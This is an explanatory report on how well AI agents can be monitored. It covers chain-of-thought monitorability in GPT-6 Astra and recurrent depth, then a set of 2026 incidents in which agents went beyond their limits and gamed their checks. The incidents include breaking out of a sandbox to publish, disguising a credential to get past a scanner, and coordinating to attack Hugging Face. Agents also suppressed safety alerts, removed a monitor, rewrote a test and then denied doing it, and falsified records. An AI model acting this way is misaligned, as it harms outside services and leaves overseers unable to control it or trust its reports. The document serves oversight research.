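In two families of openly available models, larger models had somewhat more control, though the effect levelled off. Longer reasoning reduced control, as did reinforcement learning, which cut one small model's score by more than a factor of ten. If agents keep reasoning and training for longer, the resulting loss of control might offset the gain from size.

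The test used writing in lowercase as a stand-in for abilities that matter more, such as hiding a theft, and a model might be worse at one than the other. OpenAI concluded that the danger was low for now, but said it didn't know why models had so little control over their reasoning. It promised to report the measure for its future models as an early warning.

### What changed with GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The company's *Safety overview* (2026) for the model acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it.

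OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results from an expanded version of the evaluations by Guan and colleagues. Most of the drop in monitorability came from Astra writing less. Its chains of thought were shorter and more often empty or nearly empty, and they often left out the evidence a monitor needed. In several environments, the difference largely disappeared when researchers compared chains of equal length.

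It persisted in two others. In one, a patient's opinion influenced Astra's diagnosis, but Astra gave what looked like an independent justification in its reasoning. A monitor that read this reasoning carefully could still reach the wrong conclusion. This is a more serious problem than brevity, because a developer can ask a model to write more but can't easily make it give its real reasons.

Monitors that saw only Astra's actions and answers did better than they had with Sol, partly because Astra was worse at concealing a violation in one environment. Monitors that saw everything generally did worse than they had with Sol. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it succeeded more often than Sol had, but they found no sign that it could conceal reasoning that a task required it to write out.

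At the same time, OpenAI found that Astra misbehaved less than Sol. The company used simulated tools to replay 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to coding agents. A monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without permission, compared with 73 of Sol's. Apollo Research, an outside group that looks for deception in AI systems, also found less misbehaviour in its tests of Astra. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 0.17% of runs and Sol in 36%.

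Lower monitorability makes the first of these results harder to interpret. If the monitor had caught 90% of Sol's serious misbehaviour but only 42% of Astra's, the two models would have misbehaved equally often, about 81 times each. A fall in detection that large seems unlikely, because file deletions appear in an agent's commands and monitors that saw only actions had not got worse. So Astra probably did behave better on these tasks. This conclusion is less certain for subtle misbehaviour, such as doing poor work on purpose, which can look like an honest mistake unless the reasoning reveals the intent.

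Astra also wrote that it might be facing a test in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded the tasks where either model wrote this, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags. But a model that writes less may notice a test without mentioning it. Apollo found so much awareness of testing that it did not consider Astra's low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence about its alignment.

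The UK's AI Security Institute estimated that Astra, with no written reasoning, had a 50% chance of solving mathematics problems that take a person 30.9 minutes. The figure for Sol was 3.6 minutes. Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its result. If the estimate is roughly right, the first claim in Schulz's argument became much harder to defend in a single generation of models, because far more plans now fit in the part of the computation that nobody can read.

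The institute also found that Astra followed an instruction about its reasoning on 93% of samples, compared with 48% for Sol, though Astra's control fell sharply as its reasoning got longer. Astra's reasoning was generally still understandable, but more compressed and with more unclear phrases. The institute did not test whether Astra could use these abilities to get past a monitor.

### Capability or architecture

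Days before the release, The Information reported that Astra used a technique called recurrent depth. Kahn explains that a model with this design runs text several times through the same block of layers before writing anything. If a 40-layer network runs ten of its layers four times, each piece of text goes through 70 layers' worth of processing, and the extra steps produce nothing for a monitor to read. Researchers call such internal reasoning "neuralese". The technique is attractive because it improves performance without enlarging the model and can save a great deal of computing.

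Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be breaking "one of the few redlines" in the industry. Several other critics worried more about the precedent than about Astra itself. Daniel Kokotajlo, who also used to work at OpenAI, warned that other companies might take the technique further even if OpenAI did not, and called for an industry-wide standard. A model that looped for long enough could do nearly all its planning in a form people couldn't read.

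Pachocki replied that OpenAI had limited its use of the technique to keep the reasoning readable, and that monitoring was getting harder for reasons that did not depend on the architecture. He gives three in *An Alien Mind*. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AI systems and tools. Developers have to supervise those messages, which makes it harder to leave the reasoning unsupervised. Models are also getting better at thinking about and manipulating their own reasoning, and they are becoming much more capable without any written reasoning.

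The system card partly supports his view. OpenAI is "quite confident" that changes in architecture do not explain the rise in Astra's control over its reasoning, and fairly confident that it did not significantly train on the reasoning directly. OpenAI also found that this control rose along with the ability to solve problems without writing.

That correlation doesn't settle the dispute, because recurrent depth should also help a model solve problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI could test the two explanations by training otherwise identical models with and without the loop, but it has not published such a comparison. Outsiders can't run it because they don't know the details of Astra's design.

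Something other than size also seems to have changed. In the March study, more reinforcement learning reduced a model's control over its reasoning, but it increased Astra's. OpenAI is still investigating why. The March result came from a small model trained on mathematics, so the difference may come from what developers now train models to do.

The remedy depends on whether recurrent depth or greater capability makes reasoning harder to read. If recurrent depth is responsible, developers could agree not to use it and would give up mainly efficiency. If greater capability is enough, every developer will run into the problem, and a ban on recurrent depth would only delay it. The evidence so far suggests that capability is a large part of the cause, but most of that evidence comes from the company whose design is in question.

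### Which tasks need written steps

Other research suggests the opposite, that larger models rely more on what they write. Xin (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, gave 25 openly available models a puzzle in which they had to track four letters in four boxes through a series of swaps, writing out the arrangement after each one.

Suppose the boxes hold A, B, C and D. Swapping the first two gives B, A, C, D, and swapping the second and third then gives B, C, A, D. Xin changed one written arrangement, for instance replacing B, A, C, D with D, A, C, B, and let the model continue. The model had relied on the false step if it ended with D, C, A, B, and had reached the right answer some other way if it ended with B, C, A, D.

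The smallest Qwen3 models, with 0.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), followed the false step 16 to 18% of the time, compared with 97 to 100% for those with 14 billion. Part of this rise reflects competence, since a model that can't track the boxes can't consistently follow a false step. But when Xin counted only problems where the model got the earlier steps right by itself, reliance on the false step still increased with size among the capable models.

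The models had to write out their steps to solve the longer puzzles. With four or more swaps and no written steps, every capable model did about as well as chance, which is one in 24. With two swaps and still no written steps, the smallest of the fully trained Qwen3 models was right 9% of the time and the largest 58%. So even in this experiment, larger models had started to solve the shortest puzzles without writing out the steps.

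Xin also summarises studies that found the reverse. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues reported that larger models relied less on their chains of thought in many tasks. MonitorBench, a 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, found that more capable models tended to be harder to monitor. Models were easier to monitor when the facts behind a decision shaped their intermediate reasoning as well as the final answer. Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that models struggle to evade monitors when a task requires them to write out their reasoning.

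These results fit together if a model's reliance on written steps depends on how hard the task is relative to what the model can do without them. For example, a model that can track only two swaps without writing would need to write out its steps for a four-swap problem, and a monitor could read them. A later model that can track six would no longer need to write for that problem, but it would for one with 20 swaps. As models become more capable, their reliance on written steps for any fixed task first rises, as they learn to use them, and then falls, as they stop needing them. Xin's models would be on the rising part of this curve for long puzzles, and Astra on the falling part for many short ones.

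*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) reports a finding that fits less easily. Two small models trained by reinforcement learning were less monitorable on harder tasks. This may be because many of the tests gave the model a hint and checked whether a monitor could detect its influence, and a model can copy a hinted answer without doing the work needed to solve a hard problem. If so, monitorability depends on how much reasoning the behaviour of interest requires, and the difficulty of the official task can be misleading.

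Xiong and colleagues also found that getting better at solving problems did not reliably make a model easier or harder to monitor. The training data made a large difference, and data that taught the models to follow instructions produced some of the biggest gains in monitorability, even when the researchers added it after other training. Developers may therefore be able to recover some monitorability. However, the models had only 1.5 billion and 4 billion parameters, and nobody knows whether the same training would work on a model like Astra.

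How much an overseer can learn from an agent's written reasoning depends on how much thought a harmful plan takes. An agent needs no planning to claim falsely that it ran a test, and monitors that depend on written reasoning already miss such lies. As models improve, more plans stop needing written reasoning, and the overseer may not notice when a particular plan does. A break-in that takes many dependent steps is likely to need it for longer, but the steps an agent has to write down may not reveal its purpose. For example, a driver may need to write down when a depot closes whether the plan is to rob it or to return a parcel there.

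### Reading the network itself

An overseer who can't rely on the written reasoning could examine the computation inside the model. It is an open question whether this gets easier or harder as models become more capable. In 2019, AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger reported a conjecture by Chris Olah, a pioneer of interpretability. In Olah's view, very simple models are easy to understand because they contain so little, and somewhat stronger ones are harder because their concepts are half-formed. As models approach human ability, they may become easier to understand again because they learn cleaner concepts that people recognise. Beyond that point, they may become harder to understand as they develop useful concepts that people don't have.

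A program that sorts photographs of animals might follow this path. The simplest version sorts by overall brightness, which anyone can check. A better one uses a confusing mixture of fur and grass. A good one has parts that respond to ears and snouts. A far better one might use a pattern that no biologist has named. If the conjecture is right, success with today's models would be poor evidence that the same tools will work on much stronger ones. However, nobody has been able to observe the last part of the curve.

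*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a 2025 paper from Anthropic, shows that tools for tracing a model's internal computation are useful but incomplete. The researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of internal pathways estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When they asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the carry-the-one method taught in schools. An overseer who trusted that explanation would have been wrong about the computation. However, the researchers got a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and most of those were far simpler than a day's work by an agent.

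Xiong and colleagues also examined attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier text a model draws on as it writes. The more monitorable versions paid more attention to the original question but did not generally draw more on their own reasoning when they wrote the answer. A chain of thought can therefore become more informative to a monitor without having more influence on what the model does. This is another reason Xin's measure and the monitorability scores can move in different directions.

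Pachocki compares the study of these networks to neuroscience. Researchers can identify small mechanisms, but nobody can fully describe how the whole system works. He hopes to combine chain-of-thought monitoring with monitors that have direct access to a network's internals. OpenAI is investigating such methods but has not yet shown that they can replace the chain-of-thought monitoring it is losing.

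None of these tools can certify that a model has no harmful plan. A tool that can find a known sign of deception may still miss a model that deceives without showing that sign. To estimate how often this happens, researchers need cases where they already know the truth, which they usually create by planting a fault in a model. A fault that arises naturally in a more capable model may look different. OpenAI suggests using its monitorability evaluations to compare interpretability tools with other monitors, which would at least show whether the tools catch more of the same known misbehaviour.

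The gap matters more as agents gain autonomy. Some agents have weakened the monitoring around them, as described in "Whether failures in use are found and repaired in time". OpenAI has promised not to accept a further loss of monitorability beyond a certain limit unless it has new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to unfamiliar situations. The system card doesn't specify the limit. Pachocki expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit how fast AI can progress.

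## Whether failures in use are found and repaired in time

Monitors will miss some harmful plans, whether they read an agent's actions, its reasoning or its internal computation. How much this matters depends on how soon people notice a failure and whether they can still repair it. OpenAI and other defenders of gradual deployment argue that overseers learn from each failure. In gradual deployment, a developer gives a new model to a few people, watches it, pauses it if it misbehaves, and repairs the fault before more people use it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) defends this approach on the grounds that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do.

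Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at MIRI, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that finding and repairing failures in use stops working above some level of capability, because the first serious failure may leave nobody able to repair it. They compare the problem to launching a space probe, which engineers can test repeatedly on the ground but can't reach after launch.

Even with weaker systems, a small release reveals common faults but can miss rare ones. Suppose a company lets a model do 2,000 tasks before releasing it widely. A fault that appears once in 1,000 tasks has an 86% chance of showing up. One that appears once in 100,000 has only a 2% chance, but after the wide release, at a million tasks a day, it would appear about ten times a day. The company can accept these failures if each one is minor and somebody can undo it.

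### Three failures in 2026

Three cases from 2026 show whether failures in use were found and repaired in time. All three involve OpenAI, but The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies.

The first involved an internal model that OpenAI had built to work alone for very long periods. Staff tested it on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and told it to post its results only to the company's Slack. The contest's instructions said to post them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, and the model followed those instead. Earlier models had given up when their sandbox, the closed-off computer they ran on, blocked them. This one spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then published its training method.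 OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other contestants had already read it, and six later record entries cited it. The harm was slight, but pausing the model could not undo the publication.

On another task, the same model tried to get other systems' private solutions. A security scanner blocked it because it was sending a login credential, so it disguised the credential and tried again. It told the user that it was doing this to get past the scanner.

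The second case is the July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can break into software. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages through a shared store of software packages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face.

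Many of these agents had impossible tasks. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, but those made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the expected answers, but they believed the scorer would reject answers obtained in the wrong way. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how answers were obtained, so the attack could not have improved the agents' scores.

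In the third case, two agents doing routine coding at OpenAI weakened the monitoring around them in early October. A researcher asked the first, which ran on GPT-6.1 Sol, to build test tasks from staff feedback in Slack without posting anything there. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*, the agent first decided that this rule did not cover automatic safety alerts, then reversed that decision and had a helper agent suppress them. The monitor kept recording problems, but no person received an alert.

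The second agent, which ran on GPT-6 Astra, had to copy part of an existing program. Another agent had told it never to disable the monitor. When it passed the job to a helper, it softened the instruction to monitoring "as appropriate", which the agent and the helper then took as permission to remove the monitor. They also replaced a test that required monitoring with one that required monitoring to be absent. The agent denied removing the monitor when the user asked.

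| | Long-horizon model | Hugging Face attack | Weakened monitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had OpenAI foreseen the aim? | Partly: the sandbox was there to block outside access | Yes: cheating on tests is an old problem | Yes: its automatic reviewer should have blocked attempts to get round security |
| Had it foreseen the route? | No | No: agents cooperated and used unknown software flaws | No: agents read routine instructions as permission |
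| Who noticed, and when? | OpenAI, during limited internal use | Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July; OpenAI linked it to its agents on 20 July | Nothing stopped either run automatically; OpenAI disclosed both in October |
| Harm | Unauthorised publication; an attempt to take private solutions | Break-ins at Hugging Face, OpenAI and other services | Alerts reached nobody; one program lost its monitor |
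| Main changes | New tests and training; monitoring of whole runs | Stronger isolation; monitoring of tests; faster shutdown | Reviewer now looks for disabled monitors; OpenAI plans to stop unmonitored work |

In each case, OpenAI had broadly anticipated what the agent might try to do but not how it would do it. This supports the premise that designers build safeguards against the plans they foresaw. The cases provide little evidence for or against the recognition reading, because the table, like any collection of known failures, includes only failures that somebody recognised.

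### From single actions to whole runs

OpenAI concluded from the first case that an AI assistant running for days can take steps that each look acceptable but together lead to an outcome the user would never have approved. Most controls can miss this because they judge one action at a time, blocking some and asking the user to approve others. For example, a delivery driver might borrow a customer's gate key, stop at a locksmith's, return the key and ask when the customer is going on holiday. A dispatcher who approved each of these separately could miss the signs of a planned burglary.

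A monitor that looks at the whole run can combine weak signs of harm. Suppose one run in 1,000 has a harmful purpose, and trying another way in after a refusal is twice as common in harmful runs as in innocent ones. One such attempt raises the chance of a harmful purpose to about one in 500, which is too low to justify interrupting the work. Ten independent attempts multiply the odds by 2^10 = 1,024 and raise the chance to about one half. Real attempts are unlikely to be fully independent, so the gain would be smaller.

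Chetan Arora, a software and cybersecurity specialist at Monash University, described a real case to The Indian Express. An OpenAI agent was asked to summarise public data on medical spending. When Australia's Medicare website blocked one route of access, the agent tried another. Arora argued that the system should have treated this pattern as a warning sign.

OpenAI's new monitor reads a run as it happens and can pause it and alert the user, who then decides whether to let it continue. To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity.

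In one miss, the model started a second coding session with its permission checks turned off, although it didn't need to. In another, it searched for a missing resource by logging in to its owner's other machines, and it tried but failed to get into other employees' machines. In a third, it issued a command to end every process it could on a machine, but the command timed out before running.

OpenAI published no catch rate, and replaying a run doesn't always give the same result. The replays also used situations like those that had led OpenAI to build the safeguards, so they are reasonable evidence that the repair works on known faults, but they can't show how well it works on new ones.

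Monitors that review whole runs one at a time may still miss harm that several agents cause together. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, a LessWrong page for METR's findings, worried that agents could coordinate in ways that no single transcript reveals. Arora similarly said that none of the agents in the July attack looked suspicious individually. That seems too strong, because several of them wrote plainly that they were attacking an outside company without permission, and a monitor reading one agent at a time could have flagged those statements. The worry applies better to agents that divide a harmful job into parts without discussing its purpose.

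### Early warnings

OpenAI had several chances to stop the July attack before it began. On 12 May, during training, an agent left a note in the package store asking other agents for a missing file. Later that month, an internal team saw an agent using the resulting message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that staff traced the activity to agents on the message board and decided the test did not have to stop.

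The agents then overloaded the package store, which crashed on 4 July. OpenAI's security team removed the agents' credentials, blocked the weaknesses it knew about and rebuilt the store. Rebuilding the store also wiped the message board, but the leaders of the response did not realise what the board had been for, according to OpenAI's technical incident report. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. By the next day, agents had built a new board by a different method and found another way onto the internet, much as the nearest-unblocked-strategy argument predicts.

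They broke into Hugging Face on 11 July, and Hugging Face cut them off two days later. OpenAI's next alert came on 19 July and concerned suspicious activity inside OpenAI. Investigators connected the two incidents on 20 July. That day, OpenAI also published its account of the long-horizon model, which reported no serious circumvention since the model's return several weeks earlier. The claim covered only that model's internal use. OpenAI monitored the chain of thought in most of its internal coding work, but not in the tests that led to the attack.

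Delay can also make a fault worse, because training may reward cheating that nobody has noticed. In one training run that contributed to the main model behind the attack, agents probed their surroundings more often as training went on. One agent, asked to recreate a program, found a way to copy the original and earned a high reward. Unauthorised messages between agents also became more common during a training run.

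OpenAI estimates that its current chain-of-thought monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This estimate may be too optimistic, since OpenAI used the findings of its investigation to improve its monitoring. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and nobody acted on the one on 27 June. Staff who receive the most severe alerts must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

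A fast response is possible. In July, the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that agents in its own cybersecurity tests had taken 19 actions outside their limits, in 10 of 122 runs. It stopped every run within an hour of the alert. Seventeen of the actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from GPT-5.6 Sol.

Other failures took much longer to discover. In September, outside researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had left roughly 17,000 posts on a long-dormant German wiki for software developers. OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). By the autumn, the company had warned over 100 organisations about possible unauthorised activity by its agents and was using AI to search 50 petabytes of records for more, at a reported cost of over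 $500,000 a day. Developers can learn from failures during gradual deployment only if they find them, and much of this search came after the agents had acted.

### Two tests of GPT-6 Astra

After the July attack, OpenAI built a test of whether a model stays within its limits when given a difficult or impossible hacking task. Transformer describes the test as essentially recreating the conditions that led to the attack. Without the safeguards of OpenAI's public products, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Taken at face value, these results show that the repair worked completely.

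On 28 September, UK AISI reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations. A supply-chain attack reaches its target by tampering with something the target relies on, such as software it installs. With OpenAI's cybersecurity safeguards switched off, a pre-release version of Astra completed an attack on out-of-scope targets in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

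Both results can be right, because the tests put the models in different situations. OpenAI's test closely resembled a known failure. After the attack, OpenAI expanded its training to reward agents for recognising broken tasks, asking for clarification or stopping safely. A model could learn to stop when a task looks impossible but still attack outsiders when that would help with a task that looks possible.

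Greater skill may also explain part of the difference. The institute's figures count completed attacks, so they depend on how often a model tries and how often it succeeds. If Sol tried in 60% of runs and succeeded in 10.5% of its attempts, while Astra tried in 35% and succeeded in 83%, the results would almost exactly match the reported figures. These rates are invented, but Astra is clearly better at hacking. On an OpenAI test using software weaknesses discovered between June and August 2026, Astra scored 39% and Sol scored 5.5%. Harm can therefore increase even after a repair makes a model less inclined to misbehave, if the next model is good enough at what it still tries.

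The zero is also less certain than it looks, because a model that broke its limits in 1% of runs would have a 37% chance of getting through 100 runs without doing so. Astra may also have recognised the test, and OpenAI accepts that awareness of testing limits what its alignment results show. But awareness doesn't guarantee a good score. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* estimates that Sol reasoned about how the test worked in about 98% of its runs and still failed nearly half of them. In the British simulation, awareness could make an agent behave worse, since an agent that believes its victims are imaginary has less reason to spare them.

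The October incident was another check on whether good test results carry over to real use. In OpenAI's launch tests, Astra never tried to bypass a refusal by Auto-Review, the system that checks the actions of OpenAI's agents, even when it could have. A month later, Astra removed a safety monitor during ordinary work. This doesn't contradict the test result, because the test measured what Astra did after a refusal, and in October its own reasoning had led it to conclude that it had permission.

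### Why the agents did it

A lasting repair depends on the cause. People have attributed these incidents to over-literal instruction following, persistence, and a tendency to avoid monitoring.

Unclear or conflicting instructions contributed to several of the failures. One set of the long-horizon model's instructions named Slack and another named GitHub. According to OpenAI, nobody had told the agents in the British tests in July how they could use their open internet access, and the institute considers this a possible cause. OpenAI also found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold when it runs with the software and standing instructions of the public ChatGPT. Part of the remedy may therefore be easy to implement.

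The wording of the instructions doesn't explain every failure, since a literal reader of "never disable the monitor" would have left the monitor alone. Astra softened that instruction when it handed over the job, which could be simple carelessness. While working on the long-horizon model, OpenAI had found that models got worse at retaining instructions during long runs, and that training them to retain instructions helped. These explanations fit the Sol agent less well, because it first read its rule correctly and then reversed itself.

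Persistence fits the first two cases well. Both models kept looking for a way through when earlier models would have stopped, and OpenAI had deliberately trained the main model behind the July attack to be persistent. But it doesn't explain why Astra removed a monitor that doesn't seem to have been in its way.

Some evidence suggests that agents tend to avoid monitoring, but it is ambiguous. At least 20% of the agents whose transcripts METR studied showed clear interest in tampering with their own records, and about 7% falsified some entries. In the cases METR saw, the aim was to fool the automated scorer, not people. But an agent that has learned to fool one kind of checker might also fool another. OpenAI is investigating whether its models look for reasons to avoid monitoring, and told Reuters that it does not "yet have a satisfying explanation" for the October cases.

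OpenAI plans to use paired tests to tell whether an agent that drops a safety monitor is careless or is responding to something about monitoring. Researchers could, for example, give an agent two versions of the same copying job, one with a safety monitor in the code and one with a tool that records how fast pages load. If the agent drops each 30% of the time over repeated runs, it is probably careless. If it drops the monitor 30% of the time and the other tool 5% of the time, something about monitoring is affecting its choice. OpenAI also plans to rerun agents from the point of decision and examine their internal computation.

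Clearer instructions would help when a model reads them too literally, and training a model to stop would help when it is too persistent. Neither would help much when a model avoids monitoring, and punishing the attempts that overseers catch could teach the model to hide the rest.

Finding the causes of a failure is slow. METR's investigation of the July attack took three people six days at OpenAI. They had so many records to review that they had to rely on AI agents, which were often unreliable. They mainly used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. They could not run experiments on the model most responsible because OpenAI had cut off access to it. Their remit did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, so the public has mostly OpenAI's own account of that.

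### Whether there is a second try

People were still able to respond after each of these failures. This is some evidence for gradual deployment, but Yudkowsky and Soares would also expect recoverable failures from systems at this level of capability. A record of recoverable failures can't settle the dispute, because no one would be left to record a failure that ended people's ability to respond.

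In the July attack, the agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool. Agents that wanted to stay hidden might have tried to use those credentials to stop the tool from detecting them, but these agents made little effort to avoid notice. They crashed a shared service and interfered with one another, and many wrote down exactly what they were doing.

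Stopping them also took time. OpenAI halted the tests on 20 July and reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving that family of models. Six days later, it found another version still running. This did little harm because the agents were pursuing a test score. If they had been trying to survive a shutdown, they might have had time to copy themselves elsewhere.

Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that the attack was a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get." A more capable system with similar aims would probably leave fewer traces, and one that expected to lose would have reason to wait before attacking.

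Defenders of gradual deployment can answer that the warning had an effect. OpenAI paused some of its training, cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, and now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all training and tests in which models at Sol's level or above use tools. These steps are costly, and a company that had seen no failures might not have taken them.

Whether such steps are enough depends on whether people can respond before the harm becomes permanent. Developers can measure this without waiting for a catastrophe. In July, the agents went from their first break-in at Hugging Face to control over large parts of its systems in about a day, while OpenAI's alert came after eight days. Under the 30-minute rule, people would respond well before the harm if an alert went out and reached someone. In October, the Sol agent removed the names of the people who were supposed to receive the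 alert.
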